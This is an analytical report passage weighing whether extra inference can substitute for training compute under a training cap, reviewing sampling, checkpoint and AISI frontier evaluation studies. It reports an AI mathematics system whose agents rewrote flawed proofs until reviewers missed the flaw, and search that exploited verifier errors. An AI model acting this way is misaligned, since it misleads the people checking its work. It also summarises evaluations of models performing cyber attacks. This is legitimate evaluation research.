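Exact tests avoid the problem only when they are truly exact. Suppose a test always accepts a correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and the user draws samples until one passes. A share p of all samples is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p) × f is wrong and passes. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

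p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of samples is not in this formula, so a larger sampling budget can't raise the result. With f at 1%, a model that is right 10% of the time delivers a correct answer in 92% of cases. This falls to 50% for a model that is right 1% of the time, and to 1% for a model that is right 0.01% of the time. For the last model to exceed 90%, the test would have to let through only about one in 100,000 wrong answers. A weak model therefore needs a much stricter test as well as more samples.

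In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested repeated sampling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They let models resample until a program passed the original tests, then graded it with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more false positives (wrong programs that passed the original tests), and the rate rose nearly linearly as model capability fell, across several model families. For some models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling against those tests would let them match it.

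They also calculated how many samples a user should draw when a wrong program does harm. If a false positive does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free compute. This is because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving hard tasks on which a program that eventually passes is more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a false positive was high enough, the best number of samples was zero.

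The ceiling depends on the tests as well as the model. Stroebl and colleagues used fixed, human-written tests, and most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. A state with spare serving capacity could use some of it to write more tests or examine the accepted programs. Stroebl and colleagues tried neither, but they expected model-written tests to introduce their own errors, including rejecting correct programs. Mathematics in a formal language such as Lean avoids the problem of weak tests because the proof checker accepts no false proofs.

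Their experiment also casts doubt on the 56% in *Large Language Monkeys*. In that paper, Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose and grade answers, so a wrong fix that passed counted as a success. They found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on identical code, although removing those problems changed little. In the competitive programming set, they could check the tests for 122 problems, and the tests for 35 of these rejected known correct solutions. Rejecting correct solutions lowers the measured gain from sampling.

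### A small model against one fourteen times larger

Snell and colleagues tested whether a small model with extra inference can beat a larger one when both use the same total compute, which is the question closest to a state's. They used PaLM 2-S* and a version with about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of data, and tested them on 500 MATH problems. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty for the small model, based on how often it solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

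No single method was best at every level of difficulty. On easy problems the small model did best by revising one answer repeatedly, since its first attempt was usually close. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Beam search beat best-of-N on problems of middling difficulty but got worse with more compute on easy ones, because it found solutions that exploited the verifier's mistakes, such as strings of repetitive steps or answers only one or two steps long. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no search method helped much. Choosing the method according to difficulty matched ordinary best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

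The comparison with the larger model depends on how much both models will be used. A model with M times the parameters costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. If the owner of the smaller model spends all of the difference on inference, each question can have

M + 1.5 × (M − 1) / R

times the compute of a single answer, where R is the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens over the model's life. The factor of 1.5 comes from the cost of training per token (6N) divided by the cost of inference with a verifier (4N). For M = 14, the allowance is about 258 times at R = 0.08, 63 times at R = 0.40 and 16 times at R = 11. A lightly used model leaves much more compute for each question.

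With revisions, the small model's accuracy was, in relative terms, 21.6% higher than the large model's on easy questions at the lowest ratio, 3.5% higher on medium questions at the middle ratio, and 37.2% lower on hard questions at the highest ratio. With search against the step verifier, the small model did worse in all three cases, and its accuracy was 19.1% higher, 35.6% lower and 52.9% lower than the large model's, respectively. Training and inference compute were therefore not interchangeable one for one.

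The lowest of the three ratios is the most relevant for a state under a cap, because such a state can't train the larger model at any price. An allowance of 258 times the small model's ordinary use is 2.4 OOM, or about 1.3 OOM more than the large model's own use. It substitutes for 1.15 OOM of training, which agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson's first rule that 1 to 2 OOM of inference saves about 1 OOM of training.

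The design favours the small model in two ways. The large model gave one quick answer, though its owner could also have spent compute on revisions, and the totals leave out the compute for the 2,048 attempts used to judge difficulty. Snell and colleagues did not know whether the results would carry over to subjects where answers are harder to check. They report that two other groups, Beeching and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, have since reproduced the main findings with open-weight models and other mathematics tests.

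A later experiment tested trained reasoning instead of revisions. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on answers from one much larger model. One version of each model learned from short answers, and another learned from answers with full reasoning, which were 5 to 20 times longer. On open-ended mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 55.4%, slightly more than the 14-billion-parameter model trained on short answers.

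At equal inference compute, however, a larger non-reasoning model was usually at least as good as a smaller reasoning model. Reasoning became competitive only on open-ended questions, and only in models with at least about 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about code, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model needed ten times the inference compute of a 7-billion-parameter non-reasoning model to reach a similar score. That would deter a company that can choose either model, but a state that can't train the larger one might accept the extra compute.

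The small model's success also depends on comparing it with a large model that does not reason. With the same reasoning training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.7%, 19 points higher than the small one. The small models had also learned their reasoning from a model with 235 billion parameters, so a state would already need such a model.

In more recent work, Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed search budget. In *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, they had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b propose equations to fit biological data and used a program to score each proposal's fit. Across budgets of 1 to 128 proposals, searching in rounds did better than drawing all the proposals at once or refining a single candidate. The number of proposals per round mattered most, and the best number generally rose with the budget. The details of the search algorithm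 mattered much less, which suggests that a state could get most of the benefit from simple, highly parallel programs. The study mainly measured fit to data used during the search, so some of the gain may not carry over to new data.

### Early checkpoints with more samples

A cleaner way to vary training compute is to save copies of one model, called checkpoints, while it trains. An early checkpoint has the same design as the finished model and has seen the same kind of data, but has had less training. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Huawei, tested whether an early checkpoint with several samples could match the finished model with one.

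Their most striking result concerns TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a checkpoint with 92.4% less training compute slightly outscored the finished model, with eight attempts to the finished model's one. Eight samples are 0.9 OOM of inference and the saving is 1.1 OOM of training, so the exchange rate is about 0.8 OOM of inference per OOM of training, better than most of the estimates from scaling laws. But the finished model was easy to match, since another checkpoint with 93.3% less training scored only 3 percentage points lower with a single attempt, a difference of five of the benchmark's 164 problems.

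The Pythia results allow a fairer estimate, because both checkpoints can be sampled several times. Amer and colleagues compared each model after 80,000 and 143,000 training steps, a difference of about 1.8 times in compute. On HumanEval, the early 6.9-billion-parameter checkpoint scored 13.96% with 16 samples, and the finished one scored 13.22% with 8. For this model and the 2.8-billion one, doubling the samples made up for the missing training at nearly every budget up to 64 samples. Doubling adds 0.30 OOM of inference and replaces 0.25 OOM of training, an exchange rate of about 1.2. The 1-billion model needed more than twice the samples.

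These scores are very low. With one answer, the three finished Pythia models solved 3% to 7% of HumanEval and 2% to 3% of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. On HumanEval, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 8.5% with one answer early in training and 6.7% at the end, so chance differences can be as large as the effect of training. The same early checkpoint scored only 6.47% with four answers. More attempts cannot reduce coverage, so the single answers probably came from different sampling settings. On GSM8K, the extra training hardly changed coverage, so there was little training benefit for repeated sampling to replace.

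These figures are all pass@k, so they assume a perfect checker. In one experiment, Amer and colleagues also used real selection rules. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematics and compared checkpoints after 10 billion and 50 billion tokens. In the table, "chosen" is the share of questions answered correctly when a tree search with a learned verifier picked the answer.

| Samples | Coverage, 10 billion tokens | Coverage, 50 billion tokens | Chosen, 10 billion tokens | Chosen, 50 billion tokens |
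|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.7% | 29.0% | 12.9% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 53.8% | 59.1% | 19.4% | 37.6% |
| 64 | 74.2% | 76.3% | 34.4% | 44.1% |

At 64 samples, the two checkpoints have almost the same coverage, but the one with more training is ten points ahead when the verifier chooses the answer. With a perfect verifier, doubling the samples would more than make up for the missing training, but with the real one, even quadrupling them is not quite enough. The checkpoint with less training seems to have produced correct answers that the verifier could pick out less often, much as the weaker models in the experiment by Stroebl and colleagues produced more false positives.

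These margins are small, however. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/93, which suggests that the test had only 93 questions, so a ten-point gap would be about nine questions. The two checkpoints also share the same pretraining, so the fivefold difference is only in their further training.

Amer and colleagues tried one larger model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, but only by fine-tuning it on GSM8K. Two samples from an early checkpoint beat the final checkpoint's single answer by more than ten points. Performance went up and down during fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining. They also derived a limit on how much a model can be used before the extra inference uses more compute than was saved in training, which matters for the size of a national fleet.

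### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Taking more samples never lowers accuracy if a perfect checker picks the answer, but a longer chain of reasoning can, because the model follows a single line of thought and may abandon a correct answer. PaLM 2-S* did this in over a third of cases.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes five main tasks designed to find the conditions under which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, along with 15 tasks related to safety. For some combinations of model and task, accuracy fell by more than 2% with confidence intervals that did not overlap, which was the paper's standard for counting a fall. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. The researchers built the tasks to provoke failure, so the results do not show how often it would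 happen in normal use.

Longer reasoning caused little decline on tasks where earlier researchers had found that larger models do worse than smaller ones. Scaling up reasoning and scaling up models therefore seem to fail on different tasks, and a state that used longer reasoning in place of more training could encounter errors that the larger model would not have made.

Boizard and colleagues found that, at every model size, wrong answers came with reasoning 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct answers did. The length did not necessarily cause the errors, since harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers. When they cut off long reasoning to save compute, the loss of accuracy offset the saving. A large part of a reasoning fleet's compute would therefore go to questions that the model gets wrong anyway, and this share is larger for smaller models.

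### Isolating the effect of training compute

These experiments deliberately vary training compute. Two models on the market usually also differ in data, design and post-training, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from compute. Two Pythia checkpoints come from the same run, and the two PaLM 2 models differ in parameters but not in the amount of training data. When extra samples close the gap between such models, they replace only training compute.

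Even checkpoints are an imperfect stand-in for a capped model. Developers usually make smaller parameter adjustments towards the end of a run, which improves the final model. An early checkpoint is saved before this happens, so a state that planned its whole run around the cap would probably get a somewhat better model for the same compute. The experiments may therefore slightly overstate how many samples such a state would need.

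The larger uncertainty is whether the results hold at larger scale. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 80 times less than the MIRI draft's cap and over 300 times less than DeepSeek-R1. Developers of the largest models do not publish their intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test near the frontier. The tests also cover small gaps in training compute. The Pythia checkpoints differ by 0.25 OOM. The TinyLlama and PaLM 2 comparisons cover about 1.1 OOM, which is more than the 0.6 OOM of a six-month lag but much less than the 3.5 OOM that three years of a cap would open up.

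Over a gap that wide, the exchange rate may matter less than the number of tasks on which the older model's chance of success is effectively zero. School mathematics problems can't settle this, because even a 160-million-parameter model sometimes gives the right number. Long research or engineering tasks require many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes about one attempt in 200. At 70% per step, it completes about one in 56 million.

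## Frontier models tested with larger inference budgets

A state that relied on old models would want help with long tasks, where each step depends on earlier ones, and we learn little about such tasks from school mathematics. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run leading commercial models on long tasks with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI does not train these models, so it cannot isolate the effect of training compute as the checkpoint experiments did, but it can compare a model with its successors and see whether the older one catches up with more tokens.

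### The models, the tests and the budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, giving each model the same tools, instructions and token budgets. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The study also includes results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests, one with ten models and the other with five, bringing the total to seven benchmarks and twelve models.

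| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Solve research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many academic subjects | 100 | 5 million |
| TerminalBench | Complete technical jobs through a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
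| SWE-Bench Pro | Make changes to real software that pass its tests | 100 | 30 million |
| HealthBench | Reply to medical questions, scored against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
| Cyber exercises | Find a weakness in a small, self-contained system | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

The budget counted every token the model read or wrote during an attempt. A long attempt exceeds the amount of text a model can hold at once, so whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times. If a separate model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing, the program ended the attempt.

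Each model tried each task in the five main benchmarks ten times. In five attempts, the model received only confirmation that the program had saved its answer. In the other five, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). A state would have such correctness feedback only where answers are easy to check. In the cybersecurity tests, the models always received feedback on whether they had succeeded.

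### How much the larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets published evaluations usually allow with scores at their own, larger limits. Published evaluations on the two software benchmarks limit time or turns, so the team converted those limits into tokens and used the top of the range. In the table below, ± shows the spread across models. The last column is a further calculation that divides each gain by the budget increase in orders of magnitude.

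| Benchmark | Usual budget | Expanded budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

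The usual inference budget on TerminalBench is already large, and McFadyen and colleagues raised it by only about a third, so the gain from extra inference seems small. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is close to that on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes this and related work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

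On HealthBench, the real exception, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference, and every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. A model can't test a medical reply by running it. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the flat result could also come from their simple set-up or the noisy grading.

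The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the averages, so some models gained a lot and others very little. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. This is discouraging for a state under a cap, because its best model would get older every year.

The FrontierMath figures are also imprecise. There are only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is about 1.4 problems. The problems are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

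The results also call for caution because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether they were right and 8.3 points when they did not. A state without a reliable way to check answers should therefore plan on the smaller gain at most.

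### Why failed attempts end

More tokens can help only if the model uses them. On FrontierMath with feedback, 65% of attempts ended with a correct answer, 30% ended because the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and 5% ran out of tokens. Under this protocol, a budget of 100 million tokens would not have changed the result of most failed attempts. A larger budget could help more on TerminalBench, where 13% of attempts with feedback ran out of tokens.

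Restarting can help a model that is stuck. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting the budget for one long attempt across ten shorter ones, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The estimated solve rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs a large budget to make progress.

Fresh starts helped older models more than newer ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A state with an older model should probably split its compute among more attempts than the owner of a newer model would, and it would then depend more on being able to recognise the right answer.

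### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Newer models scored higher than older ones at the largest budgets on nearly every benchmark. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into three parts:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts.
- **Reliability** is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- **Efficiency** is how many tokens it writes before it solves such a task.

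They then estimated how each part changed with a model's release date. The table converts their estimates into the change from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens written per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Cyber exercises | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
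| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber exercises, reach improved most on the harder tasks. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but by less than one might expect from three generations of models.

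An efficiency gap is the easiest kind for a state with the older model to close, because it can simply generate more tokens. The largest efficiency gain, 75% fewer tokens on the cyber exercises, is equivalent to 0.6 OOM of inference. Repeated attempts can also make up for low reliability if someone can check the answers.

Reach matters most for substitution because extra compute may not increase it at all. If the older model has no real chance of solving a task at any budget the state can afford, no multiplier k lets it match the newer model on that task. Since newer models were found to gain mainly in reach and reliability, much of their advantage is the hardest kind to replace with inference, or at least it is uncertain whether inference can replace it.

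The measured gap in reach overstates the problem, though. McFadyen and colleagues had at most ten attempts per task. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would succeed fewer than two times in ten attempts about three-quarters of the time, and they would record the task as out of reach. The same model would have about a 96% chance of solving the task at least once in 30 attempts. A state that could run hundreds of attempts and check the results would solve some of the tasks that the older models missed, but nobody has published a test at that scale to show how many.

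Two other limits of the study also suggest that it may understate what inference can achieve. All the models ran inside one simple program, with no search over partial solutions and no trained verifier, so a determined user could probably get more from each model. When the older models failed, it was often because they repeated themselves, which better software might prevent. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

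But the owner of the newer model can also use better software and larger budgets. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber exercises, newer models tended to gain more points from each tenfold increase in tokens once they could solve some of the tasks. If both sides raise their budgets equally on these benchmarks, the gap between them widens. Villalobos and Atkinson's AlphaCode fit showed the same pattern.

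### Longer cyber tasks

Cybersecurity should favour substituting inference for pretraining, because a model can try something, see at once whether it worked and try again. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests run with the security company Irregular, using budgets of up to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after 10 million tokens. The average attempt under the 50-million limit cost about $10.

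Larger budgets eventually become wasteful even here. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. On difficult tasks, it fell at first as the budget grew, because attempts had time to finish. It then rose as more of the tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong.

AISI also expresses progress as a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model completes it 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the strongest models in AISI's summary, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. Increasing inference by 1.3 OOM thus made the horizon six or seven times longer.

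We can compare this with the pace at which new models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. At that pace, new models would take about a year to lengthen it six- or sevenfold. At the growth rates used earlier, a year of progress is equivalent to about 1.2 OOM of effective training compute. The exchange rate is therefore close to 1, which is at the favourable end of the estimates from scaling laws.

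Among the tests of frontier models, this result most favors substitution, and it would more than close a six-month lag. However, it depends on the assumption that a year of progress comes entirely from training compute and better algorithms. The estimates for long tasks also rest on only six exercises that would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from 2026, did considerably better than the trend, so the same increase in tokens may now be worth less than a year.

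The comparison also assumes that the newer model stays at 2.5 million tokens. When AISI measured models from the past year at 50 million tokens, the trend was about 60% steeper. A state that used 50 million tokens would match next year's model at 2.5 million, but if its rivals also used 50 million, it would fall behind faster than before.

On attacks that require many linked steps, newer models improved results far more than extra tokens did. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the 32-step network attack and on a 7-step attack against simulated industrial equipment. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the network attack rose almost sixfold in eighteen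 months, from 1.7 with GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, the newest.

If GPT-4o had gained the full 59% from a tenfold increase in tokens, it would have completed 2.7 steps. If each further tenfold increase had added one more step, it would have needed about eight orders of magnitude more inference to match Opus 4.6 at 10 million tokens. No state could pay for that, and the assumption probably overstates GPT-4o's gains.

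McFadyen and colleagues found two plateaus in results from later models on the same network attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low number of steps and Mythos Preview near the top. Three other models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The earlier report found no plateau, but that doesn't guarantee that an older model will keep improving.

The first complete solutions needed both a new model and a large budget. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10. No model AISI tested finished the network attack with less than 30 million tokens. The result was similar on Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI's summary, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on it that earlier models could not.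 On tasks this long, training and inference seem to be complements more than substitutes.

The number of tokens required also rises steeply with the length of the task. Across AISI's cyber exercises and a set of software tasks from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, models used thousands of tokens on jobs that take a person a minute and millions on jobs that take an hour. AISI estimates that week-long jobs would need billions. Any multiplier for an older model would apply on top of these counts.

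### Search systems that newer models overtook

Some developers have built systems that use far more inference than usual on each question, and a few of these have led public benchmarks. If a newer model then beats one of them without such a system, we can see how long the extra inference kept the older model ahead and what it cost.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that produced up to 29 answers per puzzle. Three existing models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5) worked from text, from pictures of the grids or by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning together and chose the two final answers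 that the rules allow.

ARC Prize, which organises the test, ran the system on puzzles that Land had not seen. It scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had scored 52.9% at $1.90, so the system gained 20 points for about 20 times the cost. Unreliable connections to OpenAI's service inflated the system's cost. On the public puzzles, which Land had used during development, he measured 76.1% at $19.69, or about ten times the cost of GPT-5.2.

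Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. By July, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% at a negligible cost per puzzle, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The system therefore led single models for at most about five months after the announcement. In his paper, Land had already noted that models released after his submission were narrowing the gap at a fraction of the cost, and he expected any such system's advantage over its best component to shrink.

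An earlier lead lasted even less time. ARC Prize (2025) reported that in December 2025 the best single model was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%, and that a system that refined answers from Gemini 3 Pro scored higher. Land lists a system of this type, from a company called Poetiq, at 54.0% and $30.57 per puzzle. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that same month, came within about a point of Poetiq's score at a sixteenth of the cost.

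Under a cap, the newer models might never have appeared, and Land's system would have kept its lead. A state would need to know whether more inference could have raised such a system to the level of GPT-5.6. Land's records from the public puzzles suggest that this would have been difficult. The system solved 128 of the 167 tests in those puzzles. In another 17, at least one candidate answer was right, but the judges did not choose it. If they had always chosen correctly, the system would have solved about 87%, still slightly below GPT-5.6's score, which may come from a different set of puzzles.

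Land's system produced no correct answer to the remaining 22 puzzles, many of which required a long chain of dependent inferences. It drew only 29 answers, and drawing thousands might have solved some of these puzzles. But on one of them, every model made the same simplifying assumption, and Land thought no number of further answers would have helped. Scores also typically level off as a single model's thinking time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

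### Research mathematics

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. Google's *AI co-mathematician* divides a problem among several agents that work in parallel, search the literature, write code and review each other's proofs. Most of the agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some can also call Deep Think, a Google system that reasons for longer.

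Epoch AI entered the problems itself and kept them from the developers. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, the highest score at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had scored 19%, or about nine problems. The system solved three problems that no model had solved before, so extra inference and better organisation can extend the range of problems that existing models solve. It also failed on two that earlier systems had solved.

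The developers gave the system up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, whereas Epoch AI's usual tests have a strict token limit. The developers report no dollar cost, only that each attempt made about as many calls to models and tools as a long session of AI-assisted programming, so we cannot calculate an exchange rate. The system could also search the literature and use tools that Epoch AI's usual test does not offer, so some of the 29-point gain probably did not come from compute.

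The 48% and the 19% were both measured before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that a review found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's 350 problems, and that Epoch AI revised 135 of them and removed 12. The co-mathematician could have solved a problem and received no credit because the reference answer was wrong. In the extreme case where 42% of its 48 problems were impossible to get right, its 23 successes would be about 82% of the rest. A newer model's score on the corrected set therefore can't be compared directly with the 48%.

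The co-mathematician also had trouble judging its own work. When an agent could not repair a flawed proof, it sometimes rewrote the argument until the reviewing agents no longer noticed the flaw. At other times, agents and reviewers disagreed endlessly, and the reasoning got worse with each round. More compute fixes neither problem, and a state using such a system for research would still need mathematicians to read the proofs.

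### What else changes between generations

None of these cases isolates the effect of pretraining, because GPT-5.6 and the successive generations in AISI's tests also differ from earlier models in data and post-training. When a new model outperforms an old one that has a search system around it, we can conclude that something in the new model helped more than the extra inference, but not that it was a larger training run.

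There is some direct evidence that other changes matter. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both simulated attacks. AISI concluded that its estimates can change noticeably between iterations of the same model, without a new release. In AISI's data, newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

The software around a model can matter as much as its budget. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a test on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player must discover. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and summarise its history when it ran out of space, whereas the standard program dropped the oldest text. The score tripled, and the model wrote fewer tokens. A state could make changes like these without any training or additional chips.

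The MIRI draft caps training but allows some further training of existing models. If much of the improvement between generations came from post-training that fits within the draft's limit, a state could lawfully obtain part of that improvement, and its model would fall behind more slowly than AISI's comparisons imply. If most of it came from larger pretraining runs, the state would have to do without the gains in reach.

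## Comparisons of released models with different training compute

AISI could compare old models with new ones, but it could not relate the results to training compute, because most developers keep that figure secret. Outside estimates exist for many models, and we can combine them with public test results to estimate how many tokens models at each level of training compute needed to reach the same score. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) does this for the MIRI draft's thresholds. It is the most direct test so far of whether inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla was the sole author and wrote it on a fellowship at MIRI, but he was not speaking for the institute.

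### How the analysis works

The scores come from Artificial Analysis, which runs released models on standard tests and records how many tokens each one writes. The training figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Four tests had enough data: GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry), AIME 2025 (an American mathematics competition), Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla took these steps:

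1. He grouped the runs by training compute, in bands half an OOM wide, from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP.
2. He divided each group into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote.
3. He averaged the ten highest scores in each cell and joined the averages into one curve per training band.
4. On GPQA Diamond, he read off how many tokens each curve needed to reach a score of 70%.

The groups of models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, and scores stopped rising beyond a certain length of reasoning. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and one trained with 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude and notes that it agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimate.

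### Checking the exchange rate

The ratio of the two token counts is 14.4, which is 1.16 OOM, not 1.4. A gap of 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25. The "1.4" may have come from a factor of 14.

The counts are also totals for a whole run of the test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the larger model wrote about 560 tokens per question and the smaller one about 8,100 (fewer per answer if the run repeated the questions). The ratio between the models is unchanged. A few hundred tokens is a short worked answer and 8,100 is a long chain of reasoning, so the smaller model probably had a good deal of training in long reasoning and the larger one little or none. Boizard and colleagues' small models also did best against a large model that did not reason.

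Token counts also need correcting because a larger model usually needs more compute for each token, so counting tokens overstates the smaller model's relative compute use. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure but does not adjust for this. The size of the adjustment depends on how the models are built. In the older pattern, where compute per token grows with the square root of training compute, a model with ten times the training compute uses 3.2 times as much compute per token. For two OpenAI models discussed below, compute per token differs by a factor of only 1.4.

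| How we count the extra inference | Factor | OOM of inference per OOM of training |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 25 | 1.4 |
| Tokens, recalculated | 14.4 | 1.16 |
| FLOP, if the larger model costs 1.4 times as much per token | 10 | 1.0 |
| FLOP, if it costs 3.2 times as much per token | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The corrected figures imply that substitution takes less inference than he reported, at a rate at or slightly below the bottom of the range he cites in support. But they are imprecise. The bands are half an OOM wide, so models from the 10^24 and 10^25 bands could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. This alone would allow a rate, in tokens, from 0.8 to 2.3.

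On the long-document test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. The token count is even more misleading here, because it covers only what the model writes, while each question comes with roughly 100,000 tokens to read. For example, if the larger model writes 1,000 tokens and the smaller one writes 10,000, they process 101,000 and 110,000 tokens in total, a difference of 9%. The smaller model could then use less compute overall if it uses less per token.

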